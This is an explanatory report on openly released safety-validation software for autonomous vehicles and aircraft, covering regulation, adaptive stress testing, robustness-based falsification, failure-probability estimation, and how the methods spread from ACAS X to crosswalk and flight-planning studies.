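# Open Release of Safety Validation Tools for Autonomous Systems

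## What safety validation is, and what developers release

Safety validation means gathering evidence that a system is acceptably safe in the conditions where people will use it. For self-driving cars, drones and aircraft software, much of that evidence comes from software that simulates traffic or flight, searches for situations that end in a crash, and scores the outcome. Universities, companies and public agencies have released a good deal of this software for anyone to download, along with test scenarios, recordings of real traffic and written methods. This report covers how such tools reach other developers, what they do for developers too small to build their own, and what can go wrong when everyone, including competitors and attackers, has the same validation methods.

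On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and their virtual testing tools must meet credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A company that tests its car in a downloaded simulator will therefore have to show that the simulator is credible. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

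### The basic terms

The system under test is the software whose safety is being evaluated. For a small company building a driverless shuttle for a hospital campus, it is the program that steers and brakes the shuttle. Writers on driving often call the vehicle that carries this software the ego vehicle.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the company intends the shuttle to operate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, includes in these conditions limits on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic. The shuttle's domain might be campus roads in daylight without snow, at speeds up to 25 km/h.

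A scenario is a described situation in which the company tests the system, such as an ambulance reversing out of its bay while a visitor crosses behind it. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) splits a scenario into a static part (the road layout, the signs and the number of other moving things) and a dynamic part (where everything starts and how it moves from step to step). The Commission's 2022 text distinguishes nominal scenarios (the ordinary traffic the vehicle can expect to meet), critical scenarios (such as heavy rain or low sun glaring into a camera) and failure scenarios (in which a component of the vehicle or its driving system breaks).

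A simulator is a program that computes how a scenario unfolds. In closed-loop simulation, the shuttle's actions change what happens next. For example, if it brakes early, the visitor has time to cross. Open-loop testing only compares the software's output with a recording, so the visitor moves the same way whatever the software does. Simulation gives the tester more control than a closed track does, and far more than a public road. Li and colleagues consider road driving necessary but say it covers rare incidents poorly.

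The results of all this testing go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a legal article on the draft UN rules, describes the safety case as the organising mechanism by which a manufacturer shows that it has defined its safety objectives, dealt with the hazards and validated the system sufficiently for its intended scope. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on how to structure such arguments, says a safety case consists of the argument itself and the documents that hold the evidence and context it refers to. Test results alone are not enough, because someone has to write down why these tests, in this simulator, are evidence that the shuttle is safe on this campus.

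### Verification and validation

Verification shows that a product meets each of its requirements, or "shall" statements, according to NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*. Validation shows that the product does what people need it to do in the place where they will use it. NASA's *Product Verification* phrases the verification question as "Was the end product realized right?" and the validation question as "Was the right end product realized?"

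Suppose the shuttle company requires its shuttle to stop at least two metres short of any stationary object taller than 50 cm. Its engineers drive the shuttle at a box on a test track two hundred times, and it stops every time. That is good verification evidence. But a patient who has collapsed on the road is less than 50 cm high, so the shuttle can meet its requirement and still run the patient over. Validation ought to catch this flaw in the requirement, because it compares the product with actual conditions on a hospital campus.

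The distinction matters for released software because most failure-search tools test a safety property that the user has specified. If that property repeats the 50 cm rule, no search will report the fallen patient as a failure. People still have to choose the property, which the released software does not supply. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that many of the algorithms serve verification as well as validation, but they prefer the word "validation" because it stresses testing full prototypes in simulated working conditions.

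Formal verification aims to prove that a system is safe under every disturbance the environment could produce. However, it requires a mathematical model of the system and scales badly. Analysts can prove properties of small neural networks, but generally not of networks with millions or billions of parameters. The alternative is black-box testing, which searches for failures using only the system's inputs and outputs. It can't guarantee safety, but it works on almost any system.

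### Three tasks for a search

Corso and colleagues describe a set-up in which an adversary (a piece of software) disturbs the simulated world to make the system fail. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation*, an account of the survey for a wider audience, gives sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather as examples of disturbances. A failure usually takes a sequence of disturbances, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. The tester may also have a model of how probable each sequence is, based on expert judgement or recorded data. The survey distinguishes three tasks within this set-up.

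- **Falsification** is the search for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system break the stated safety property.
- **Most-likely failure analysis** is the search for the failure whose sequence of disturbances is the most probable under the model.
- **Failure probability estimation** asks how often the system would fail if disturbances came along as the model predicts.

A toy example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose exactly three sequences of events cause the shuttle to collide. A visitor steps out between parked vans while low sun blinds the camera, on 10 trips in a million. A cyclist swerves across the shuttle's path at the worst moment, on 1 trip in a million. An ambulance reverses just as a sensor drops out, on 1 trip in ten million. Falsification succeeds if it finds any of the three, even the ambulance. The most-likely failure is the visitor in the sun, which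 an engineer would want to fix first. The failure probability is the sum, about 11 in a million trips. Purely random simulation would need about 90,000 trips, on average, to find its first collision, which is why the field has put so much effort into guided search.

The second and third answers depend on the accuracy of the probability model. If the company misjudges how often visitors step out between vans, it gets the wrong ranking of failures and the wrong total, even if the software is flawless. Falsification needs no such model, but it can return a failure too contrived to justify redesigning a shuttle.

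Corso and colleagues describe the third task, estimating failure probability, as important for acceptance and certification, but the tools of the time supported it least. Every tool in their survey could falsify. Among the academic tools, they credit only the AST Toolbox with most-likely failure analysis. It implements adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning or tree search to find likely failures in simulation. The one commercial product that estimated failure probabilities, TrustworthySearch API, was proprietary, and most academic tools did not estimate them. A developer relying on free tools could therefore find failures far more easily than it could estimate how rare they were. Even a long search that finds no failures leaves some doubt about whether a system is safe, and Stanford AI Lab lists how confident anyone can be in that case as an open question.

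### The layers that developers can release separately

Safety validation has at least six layers, and a developer can publish any of them without the others. Suppose the shuttle company has only its own driving software.

A search algorithm is the most portable layer, because a black-box method works without knowledge of the system's design. Stanford AI Lab describes a case in which researchers found failures in an aircraft collision avoidance system without seeing the simulator's internal state. They could influence events only through the seed of its random number generator. The shuttle company could use the same kind of algorithm on its own software, but it would first need a simulator for the algorithm to disturb, a safety property, and (for anything beyond falsification) a probability model of its campus. It might also need to buy software, because most of the tools in the 2020 survey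 were built around MATLAB and Simulink, a commercial programming environment and its modelling companion.

With a released simulator, the company can drive a virtual shuttle down a virtual street thousands of times without endangering anyone. It still needs a map of the campus, models of its cameras and of how its brakes behave on wet tarmac, and measurements to show that these models match the real things. Li and colleagues warn that unrealistic limits on speed or acceleration are enough to produce wrong conclusions about how an autopilot would cope in a critical situation.

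Scenario libraries save the company from having to imagine every difficult situation itself. However, a library that other people built for city streets may not contain a reversing ambulance, and it may include scenarios that the shuttle could not possibly survive. Li and colleagues call the second problem false rejection. For example, a simulated car cuts in so late that no vehicle with those brakes could have stopped, but the test counts a failure against the software. Testers also tend to assume that an autopilot that passes a hard test will pass easier versions of it. Li and colleagues tried eight openly available autopilots, and most violated this assumption or a related one, that an autopilot able to complete a manoeuvre from one starting point can also complete it from any intermediate point. Passing the listed scenarios is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an autopilot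 will pass similar unlisted ones.

Metrics let two developers compute the same number in the same way. A common one is time to collision. For a vehicle closing on another in a straight line at constant speed, the EU regulation calculates it by dividing the distance between them by their relative speed, so a gap of 10 metres closing at 5 metres per second gives 2 seconds. A pass criterion is the published rule used to decide whether 2 seconds is acceptable. Anyone who adopts the rule still has to work out whether its threshold suits their own vehicle, such as a slow shuttle full of frail passengers. Too loose a threshold produces false acceptance. Li and colleagues give the example of a green light that the vehicle can pass without changing speed, where careful and reckless software both score a pass. Even under the UN rules, developers will often have to argue for their own thresholds. According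 to GlobalAutoRegs, which publishes records of the forum's sessions, Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

Recorded driving data can supply both scenarios and probabilities. Testers extract scenarios from collections such as the Waymo Open Dataset and nuScenes, and a developer can use the same data to count how often pedestrians do something unexpected. But the recordings come from other vehicles, with other sensors, on other roads. They show how people behaved around the recording vehicle, so nobody in them reacts to the shuttle. To run closed-loop tests with the data, the company must add a simulator and a model of how people respond.

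Written procedures are the easiest layer to copy. Examples include the NASA pages on verification and validation and the EU regulation, which sets criteria for assessing a manufacturer's results from virtual tests. Another is the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues, which the programme of JuliaCon (2025), a conference on the Julia programming language, describes as free to download. The shuttle company can learn from documents like these which steps to take and in what order. It must then write or borrow all the code, and it needs someone experienced enough to know when a step has gone badly.

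Deciding which layers to share and which to keep private involves commercial interests as well as engineering. Mohammad Musa of the company Deepen AI and Muhammad Zain Khawaja of the Autoware Foundation propose a division in *Open Safety is the Shortcut to Safer ADAS/AD*, a Mobility Engineering article on driver assistance and automated driving. They want the industry to share scenario libraries, metrics with pass/fail criteria, test harnesses (the code that connects a system to a test) and audit records, and to keep perception and planning models, data collection and data curation private. The article is advocacy and offers no measurements to support its promise of faster certification. Its division is still a useful guide to what a company might share, since few customers choose a car for its test scenarios.

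### Licences, and who does the releasing

A licence states what a recipient may do with a release. Permissive licences, such as MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0, let anyone use, change and resell the code if they keep the notices and meet a few other light conditions. Copyleft licences, the best known of which is the GNU General Public License (GPL), grant the same freedoms but require anyone who distributes a modified version to offer it, with its source code, under the same licence. Non-commercial licences allow research and teaching but forbid use in a business. When access is on request, the owner decides case by case who gets a copy and on what terms.

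"Source available" means only that outsiders can read the code. "Open source" usually also means that anyone may use, modify and redistribute it for any purpose, including commercial ones. A simulator posted publicly under a non-commercial licence is source available. The shuttle company may study it but may not use it to test a shuttle it intends to sell.

Universities have released most of the search tools, often as experimental prototypes. Corso and colleagues list S-TaLiRo under the GPL, Breach and FalStar under BSD, and the AST Toolbox under MIT. The companies in their survey sold search tools and kept the algorithms proprietary, though companies do release other material, such as Waymo's driving data. Public agencies mostly contribute rules and handbooks, but their researchers sometimes work on tools. Ritchie Lee, who co-wrote the survey, worked at NASA's Ames Research Center and led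 the paper behind AdaptiveStressTesting.jl, an Apache-licensed relative of the AST Toolbox. Foundations such as Autoware support open-source driving software and work on common standards.

Tools developed by academics are not always available to download. In a 2019 competition between falsification tools, a research prototype called falsify had the most success. On some of the benchmark problems, it needed just one simulation after training to find a failure. A published paper explains how to recreate the work, but Corso and colleagues found no code online.

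## How a released failure-search tool works

The AST Toolbox's developers published their method along with the code. The project's page, Stanford Intelligent Systems Lab's *Adaptive Stress Testing Toolbox* (2020), describes it as a toolbox for "worst-case validation". That is a little misleading, because the software looks for the most likely crash in a simulator rather than the most severe one.

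### One run of the search

Adaptive stress testing uses a simulator to pit the system under test against a search algorithm that controls the disturbances. The algorithm replays the same situation thousands of times and uses the scores from earlier attempts to choose the next disturbances.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes the search for failures as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. The model consists of states (where everyone is and how fast they are moving), actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action, and a reward at each step. The search algorithm makes the decisions, although readers who know the model from robotics may expect the car to make them. Each action is a disturbance, and the car is part of the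 surroundings.

One run at a crosswalk goes like this:

1. The tool initialises the simulator, which puts everything back at its starting point. In the 2020 example, the car is 35 metres from the crosswalk and moving at 11.2 metres per second (about 40 km/h). A pedestrian starts two metres away, walking at 1 metre per second.
2. The search algorithm chooses a disturbance. This sets the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed.
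3. The simulator applies the disturbance, the driving software reacts to what its sensors report, and everything moves forward by one time step.
4. The tool checks whether the car has hit the pedestrian or the time limit has passed. Either one ends the run.
5. The tool computes a reward from the probability of the disturbance and the result of the check.
6. The algorithm updates its record of which disturbances have paid off, then chooses the next disturbance or starts a new run.

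The update depends on the algorithm. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use a tree search, in which each branch is a sequence of disturbances that the algorithm has already tried. At each branching point, it picks the disturbance with the highest value of

Q + c √(log N / n)

Q is the average reward past runs collected from this choice onwards. N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of times the algorithm has made this choice there, and c sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried choices. A disturbance with good past results has a high Q. A rarely tried one has a small n, which makes the square root large, so the algorithm tries it again. A separate rule limits how many different disturbances the algorithm tries at one point. With the settings Lee and colleagues used, a point with 100 visits has about 25. When a run leaves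 the known tree, the algorithm finishes it with random disturbances and then updates the averages along the branch.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, also tried a neural network, which outputs an average disturbance and a spread around it. They compared it with the tree search in three crosswalk set-ups, with one or two pedestrians. Both methods found collisions in all three, but the network found more likely ones and used fewer simulator steps. Much of the gap in likelihood came from small sensor errors that the tree search left in at every step, which added up over a long run. The car was also easy to make crash because its software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, and the researchers acknowledged that it was not a safe model.

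### The reward function

Let E be the set of failure states, such as every state in which the car is touching the pedestrian. The search has to find the sequence s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ with the highest probability, on condition that the final state sₜ is in E. Reinforcement learning only maximises a sum of rewards, so the reward has to encode that condition. In the 2020 paper, Koren and colleagues give it three cases:

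- R(s) = 0 if the state is a failure (s ∈ E)
- R(s) = −α − βf(s) if the run reaches the time limit T without a failure (s ∉ E, t ≥ T)
- R(s) = −g(a) − ηh(s) at every other step (s ∉ E, t < T)

The constant α is a large penalty for a run that ends without a failure. The function f(s), weighted by β, is an optional hint about how close the run came to a failure. At the crosswalk, f(s) is the final distance between the car and the pedestrian, so a near miss receives a smaller penalty than a wide one. The function g(a) is the penalty for disturbance a, which should be low for ordinary behaviour and high for very unusual behaviour. Users can add another hint at each step, h(s), weighted by η.

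The penalty for each disturbance should be proportional to the negative logarithm of its probability. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, but the algorithm adds rewards. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is also the most probable failure.

The signs in Koren and colleagues' 2020 paper need checking before anyone codes from it. They recommend a g(a) proportional to log P(a), and in two of their three examples they set it to log P(a) itself. Because the reward formula subtracts g(a), this rewards improbable disturbances, the opposite of what they intend. A developer who worked from the formula alone could end up with a search for the least likely failures. Their crosswalk example also lists α as −100,000, which would reward the search for finding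 no failure. These appear to be slips of notation. Lee and colleagues have the sign right and give each ordinary step a reward of log p.

At the crosswalk, g(a) is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance is from the average one, in units of the normal spread. It is a convenient but inexact substitute for log probability, which falls with the square of that distance if disturbances follow a bell curve. Suppose the pedestrian makes one lurch of size 3 in one run and two lurches of size 2 in another, and otherwise behaves normally. The squared distances add up to 9 and 8, so the run with two lurches is more probable. The distances themselves add up to 3 and 4, so the reward is higher for the run with one lurch. The "most likely failure" is therefore an approximation even when the search works perfectly.

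### A crosswalk worked by hand

This made-up example has three time steps. At each step, the pedestrian keeps walking normally (probability 0.9), the pedestrian starts running (0.09), or the sensor places the pedestrian a metre too close to the kerb (0.01). The penalties, α = 10,000 and β = 1,000 per metre of separation, come from the 2019 crosswalk study.

| Sequence | Outcome | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Reward at the end | Total |
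|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, run, run | Collision | 0.9 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.00729 | −4.92 | 0 | −4.92 |
| Walk, sensor error, sensor error | Collision | 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00009 | −9.32 | 0 | −9.32 |
| Walk, walk, walk | 3 metres apart | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | −0.32 | −13,000 | −13,000.32 |

Neither collision incurs the penalty. The one with the running pedestrian scores higher because it is 81 times as probable, so the search would return it as the most likely failure.

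α has to be large because the safe crossing is by far the most probable sequence and would score highest on log-probabilities alone. The distance term also guides the search toward a collision long before it finds one, because a run that ends with the car one metre from the pedestrian scores about −11,000, which is higher than −13,000.

Some systems have no obvious measure of distance to failure. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that the algorithm may then learn to choose only likely disturbances and never find a failure. They adapted go-explore, an algorithm for problems where rewards give little guidance. It begins with a broad tree search and then uses deep reinforcement learning to make the result more robust. At a simulated crosswalk, it found failures without a measure of distance to failure in cases where other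 reinforcement learning methods could not. The AST Toolbox offers it as an option, but users must first install a separate database.

### Attaching the search to a private system

The search deals with the simulator through three functions:

- Initialise resets the simulator to a starting state.
- Step applies a disturbance, moves time forward, and returns the probability of the step and whether a failure has occurred.
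- IsTerminal reports whether the run is over.

A company can write these functions around its own simulator and run everything on its own computers, so it never has to show its driving software to Stanford or anyone else. According to AST Toolbox's *Usage*, the company does this by writing three classes. ASTSimulator gives the toolbox control of the simulator, ASTSpaces defines the possible states and disturbances, and ASTReward computes the reward. The toolbox then combines them into a "gym environment", a common format for reinforcement learning problems, so that existing algorithms can run on it.

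Some simulators don't let outsiders set the disturbances directly, so Lee and colleagues control the seed, the number that starts a simulator's pseudorandom number generator. The same seed always produces the same draws, so the search can pick a seed for each step and return to any earlier situation by replaying the seeds that led there. This works only if all the simulator's randomness comes from the generator. The simulator must also report how probable each draw was, so its owner may have to do some programming before it can serve as a black box.

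Lee and colleagues used this method on ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing. The agency gave them prototypes as compiled programs with a hidden internal state. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, where two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. These are not accident rates, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, and many of the failures required pilots to fly in ways they rarely do. In a timed comparison on a laptop, plain random simulation found no near mid-air collisions.

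One of the three-aircraft failures came from a real flaw in ACAS X. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. In rare arrangements, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and got the same vertical instruction, so they converged without separating in height. The ACAS X developers already knew about the problem, which makes it a useful check on the search method, because the search found the flaw independently and without access to the software's internals.

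The interface also lets users compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, with the same seeds, and rewarded the search when one system failed and the other did not. They searched 2,700 starting encounters in each direction and kept the ten best runs from each. They found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. A small developer could use the same technique to check whether a software update causes crashes that the previous version avoided.

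A mistake in anything the user supplies (the simulator, the disturbance model or the definition of failure) carries over into the result. In the 2019 crosswalk study, Koren and colleagues modelled a pedestrian who on average holds course, with random accelerations drawn from a bell curve. They chose the spread of the curve so that the pedestrian would cross the road, not to match recorded behaviour. They acknowledged that a real pedestrian's movement may also depend on where the car is and how much attention the pedestrian is paying. The collision identified as "most likely" was therefore the most likely one under their pedestrian model.

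The definition of failure matters just as much. If E contains every collision, a bump at walking pace counts the same as a fatal impact. After the search finds a failure, it looks only for more probable ones, regardless of severity. A developer who mainly cares about serious injuries would have to define E more narrowly, for example as collisions above 20 km/h.

### Searching by robustness

S-TaLiRo and Breach, two of the free tools in the 2020 survey, take a different approach. The user writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. The software then calculates the requirement's robustness, a number that measures how far a run stayed from breaking it. Corso and colleagues give this formula for the absence of a near mid-air collision:

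□ ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100)

The box means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". At every moment, it must not be the case that the horizontal distance d_h is under 500 feet and the vertical distance d_v is under 100 feet. This is the same as requiring that at least one of the distances is large enough at all times. To calculate the robustness, the software takes the larger of d_h − 500 and d_v − 100 at each moment, and then the smallest of these values over the whole run:

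robustness = minimum over time of max(d_h − 500, d_v − 100)

Suppose two aircraft are 600 feet apart horizontally and 80 feet vertically at one moment, and 450 and 130 feet apart at the next. The larger margin is 100 feet at the first moment and 30 at the second, so the robustness is the smaller of these, 30. The requirement holds narrowly. If the second distances were 450 and 80 feet, the robustness would be −20, and the search would have found a failure.

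Falsification then means finding the disturbances that give the lowest robustness, and a tool can use a general-purpose optimiser for this. Simulated annealing, for example, makes a random change to the disturbances and keeps it if robustness falls. It sometimes also keeps a change that raises robustness, to avoid getting stuck. Such methods optimise the whole sequence of disturbances at once, which becomes very hard when runs are long. Robustness can also be a poor guide when a requirement mixes different quantities. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with larger numerical values can dominate it.

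Falsification by robustness searches for the deepest violation, or stops at the first one it finds, while adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable failure. Falsification would rank a direct hit between two aircraft above a much more probable pass at 480 feet horizontally and 90 feet vertically. Adaptive stress testing would return the pass. But falsification doesn't need disturbance probabilities, and temporal logic is good at expressing rules about timing, such as a requirement that a shuttle stop within five seconds of an ambulance turning on its lights. Users can also combine the approaches by using robustness as the hint f(s) in adaptive stress testing.

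### Estimating how often the system fails

Neither search measures how often the system fails. Koren and colleagues say that the probability of the most likely failure limits how likely any other single failure can be, but the total probability of failure can be much higher. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million, and ten thousand others each have a probability of one in ten million, the total is about one in a thousand.

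Adaptive multilevel splitting estimates the total by approaching the failure in stages. A car that hits a pedestrian must first come within ten metres, then within five, then within one. Each stage is fairly common among the runs that have reached the stage before, so a modest number of simulations can measure it. The probability of failure is the product of these conditional probabilities. In the version that Corso and colleagues describe, the algorithm sets the stages as it goes:

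1. Draw a batch of disturbance sequences from the probability model, simulate them all, and rank them by how close they came to failure.
2. Keep the closest tenth, for example. The least close of these sets the new threshold, and 0.1 is the first factor in the product.
3. Copy the survivors until the batch is back to its original size.
4. Give each copy a random walk, which means making a series of small changes to its disturbances and simulating each change. The walk must stay within the threshold and respect the probability model.
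5. Repeat from the ranking until the threshold reaches actual failure, then multiply the factors.

The saving can be very large. The following is arithmetic, not an experiment. Suppose the true failure probability is one in a million, and the method uses six levels that each keep one tenth of 1,000 samples. Six factors of 0.1 multiply to one in a million. If the samples at each level are independent, the relative error is approximately

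√(6 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000)) = √0.054 ≈ 23%

Plain Monte Carlo simulates random trips and counts the failures. Its relative error after n runs is about 1/√(n × 0.000001), so reaching an error of 23% takes about 19 million runs.

| | Plain Monte Carlo | Multilevel splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error | 23% | 23% at best |
| First batch | 19 million runs | 1,000 runs |
| Random walks | None | 5 rounds × 1,000 copies × 10 moves = 50,000 runs |
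| Total | About 19 million runs | 51,000 runs |
| Time at one second per run | About seven months | About 14 hours |

Following the survey's algorithm exactly as printed adds one more round of random walks after the last level, for a total of 61,000 runs. Plain Monte Carlo would still need about 300 times as many.

The 23% is a best case, because the samples are not really independent. Each survivor has about ten copies, and if ten small moves leave the copies nearly identical, 1,000 samples carry much less information than 1,000 independent ones would. Splitting can also miss a whole type of failure. If one kind of crash looks harmless until the last moment, the early rounds may discard every run heading towards it, and the estimate will be too low. Repeating the entire calculation several times would show how much the estimate varies, but every repeat might miss the same kind of crash.

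The main alternative is importance sampling. The tester draws disturbances from an altered model in which failures are more common, then weights each run to correct for the change. If the altered model makes a particular crash 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a crash. A badly chosen model gives a few runs enormous weights, which makes the estimate unreliable. The cross-entropy method is meant to avoid this by repeatedly refitting the model to the runs that came closest to failure.

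### Weaknesses and remedies

With its ordinary reward, adaptive stress testing tends to return the same crash repeatedly, often one that no driver could have avoided. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side, and used the search to find 25 failures. The pedestrian caused all 25, typically by moving towards the front car after it had stopped, so the results gave engineers almost no information about how to improve the car.

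Their first remedy was to add a reward for failures unlike those already found. To compare two failures, they divided each path into the same number of segments, took the centre of each segment, and averaged the distances between matching centres. With the same number of search iterations, the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures, but in four the front car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the rear car came too close to the front one. Because the search now rewards novelty as well as probability, it may pass over a likely failure that resembles one already found.

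Their second remedy was to count only collisions that were the car's fault. They judged fault using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that defines safe distances and proper responses to danger. With the ordinary reward, most collisions in a one-pedestrian test were not the car's fault. When the reward was based on blame, the car broke the rules in every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the time steps.

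However, the verdict depends on the numbers in the rules. Corso and colleagues set the reaction time to zero because their simulated car reacted instantly, and they advised industrial users to choose such values carefully. In the two-car scene, the rear car starts 17 metres behind the front one, at 12.5 metres per second against 11.1. Applying the researchers' formula with their other settings gives a minimum safe gap of 2.4 metres for a reaction time of zero and 17.3 metres for a reaction time of one second. With the one-second value, the rear car is too close from the start.

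Busy scenes cause a different problem because they have so many possible situations. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, allowed each vehicle 900 possible states, based on its position, speed, lane and turn signal. Five vehicles then have about 590 trillion combinations. To avoid searching them all, the researchers analysed the tested car with each of the other four vehicles separately, and trained a neural network to combine the results. They tried this on a car making a left turn through traffic. About 22% of the simulations guided by this method ended in a collision, compared with 0.11% of random ones. In one crash, another driver signalled a turn but went straight on, and the tested car pulled out too early.

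The 22% measures how efficiently the search produces crashes, not how often the car would crash on a road. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers let only one of the other vehicles deviate from normal driving at each time step. This reduced the possible disturbances per step from 2,401 to 28, but it ruled out any crash that requires two drivers to make a mistake at the same moment. The method must also read the positions and speeds of the vehicles, which makes it less convenient than a search that only sets seeds.

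Even with these remedies, an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no failure is possible. Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, and they could not say whether none was possible or the search had missed one. Plain random simulation is much worse at finding failures, but runs without a failure can put an upper limit on the failure probability. If the simulator and the disturbance model are right, about 3 million such runs give 95% confidence that the probability is below one in a million. This calculation doesn't apply to a guided search, because its runs are not random draws from the model.

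Testers can also measure coverage, which is how well their tests fill the space of possible disturbances. Corso and colleagues describe one measure, the size of the largest region that contains no test. This size is hard to compute when there are many kinds of disturbance, and a small untested region can still contain a crash. Testers can check the search more directly by planting a known fault in a copy of the software and running the search on that copy. If the search misses the fault, its clean result on the real software means very little, and even if it finds the fault, the tester knows only that it can find faults of that kind.

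## How a method passes from one developer to another

The inventors of adaptive stress testing were the first to run it on a real aircraft system, and at least one of them took part in each of the main applications that followed. The method was used first for aircraft collision avoidance, then for self-driving cars, and then for flight planning. Its developers released at least four packages during this time: AdaptiveStressTesting.jl, the AST Toolbox, POMDPStressTesting.jl and AdaStress. This history helps show how much a method spreads through released code and how much through people who already know how to use it.

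### From aircraft to crosswalks

Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and three colleagues published a paper in 2015 on the method as applied to aircraft collision avoidance. For the fuller study of ACAS X, Lee and colleagues had access to prototypes because they were on the team validating the system. They also had a statistical model of how aircraft encounter each other, learned from a large amount of radar data covering the national airspace. Anyone who downloaded only the search code would have had to find substitutes for the prototypes and the model.

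The results went back to the ACAS X developers. In several failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to react to the first instruction, and one aircraft then started its climb from underneath the other. In others, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards a passing aircraft. ACAS X could prevent some of these failures by intervening earlier, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts, and the designers had to weigh that frequent nuisance against the risk of a very rare collision.

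Grouping the runs by starting encounter also changes the comparison with the older TCAS system. The 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed came from 10 starting encounters, while the 39 in which only TCAS failed came from 22. Counting runs alone therefore understates how widespread the weakness in TCAS was. RTCA, the US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. Lee and colleagues say their results informed development and risk assessment, which is a weaker claim than saying the search changed the design. The developers already knew about the three-aircraft flaw.

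Extending the method to driving relied on its mathematical formulation and on two of the people who developed it, Lee and Kochenderfer. They worked with Mark Koren and Saud Alsaif on the crosswalk study, which needed a new simulator, disturbance model and definition of failure. The Python toolbox came out of this line of work.

A method can change when people summarise it. In their 2020 paper, Koren and colleagues describe the ACAS X study as a search with an infinite penalty for finding no failure and no hints about how close a run came to one. Lee and colleagues do include a hint in their article, the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. Koren and colleagues also write the transition probability backwards, as the probability of the earlier state given the later one. The two papers may describe different versions of the study. But a developer who built a search from the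 summary would have an algorithm with nothing to guide it towards a collision until it found one by chance, and would have to look at working code to discover what was missing.

### Flight planning at GE

The next application was to a commercial product. A flight management system guides an airliner along its route, and its trajectory predictor turns a list of waypoints into a detailed path. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested a predictor that was still in development. The team came from Stanford, NASA Ames, GE Aviation and GE Global Research. GE supported the work through the Stanford Center for AI Safety, and a NASA project paid for part of it.

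The predictor describes a flight path as straight lines and turns. For each turn, it gives a length that should equal the radius multiplied by the angle. Moss and colleagues counted a failure whenever the length differed from that product by more than 10 feet.

They couldn't use the method as it stood. The original search disturbs a simulation one step at a time and checks the result after each step, whereas the predictor needs the whole flight plan before it produces any output. They therefore treated each waypoint as a step, ran the predictor only when the plan was complete, and passed the final score back to the earlier choices. This also saved time, because running the predictor was the slow part.

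They gave four methods 5,000 runs each, on simulated flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles.

| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | First failure at run |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from the navigation database | 0 | None |
| Plain random simulation | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 |

The gap between 24 and 4,394 is large, especially since the researchers helped the cross-entropy method by starting it with waypoints about one nautical mile apart instead of fifty. The predictor turned out to fail when waypoints were close together. Under the researchers' model, the failures found by adaptive stress testing were also about ten times as likely as those found by random simulation.

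The 4,394 failures represent a smaller number of distinct bugs. For roughly the first 500 runs, the search behaved much like random simulation. It then exploited the failures it had found, producing many that differed only slightly. Many came from two identical waypoints in a row, which Moss and colleagues describe as possible but unlikely. The more interesting failures, which only adaptive stress testing found, had waypoints that were close together but not identical. In one example, the waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn continued for some three nautical miles past its intended end.

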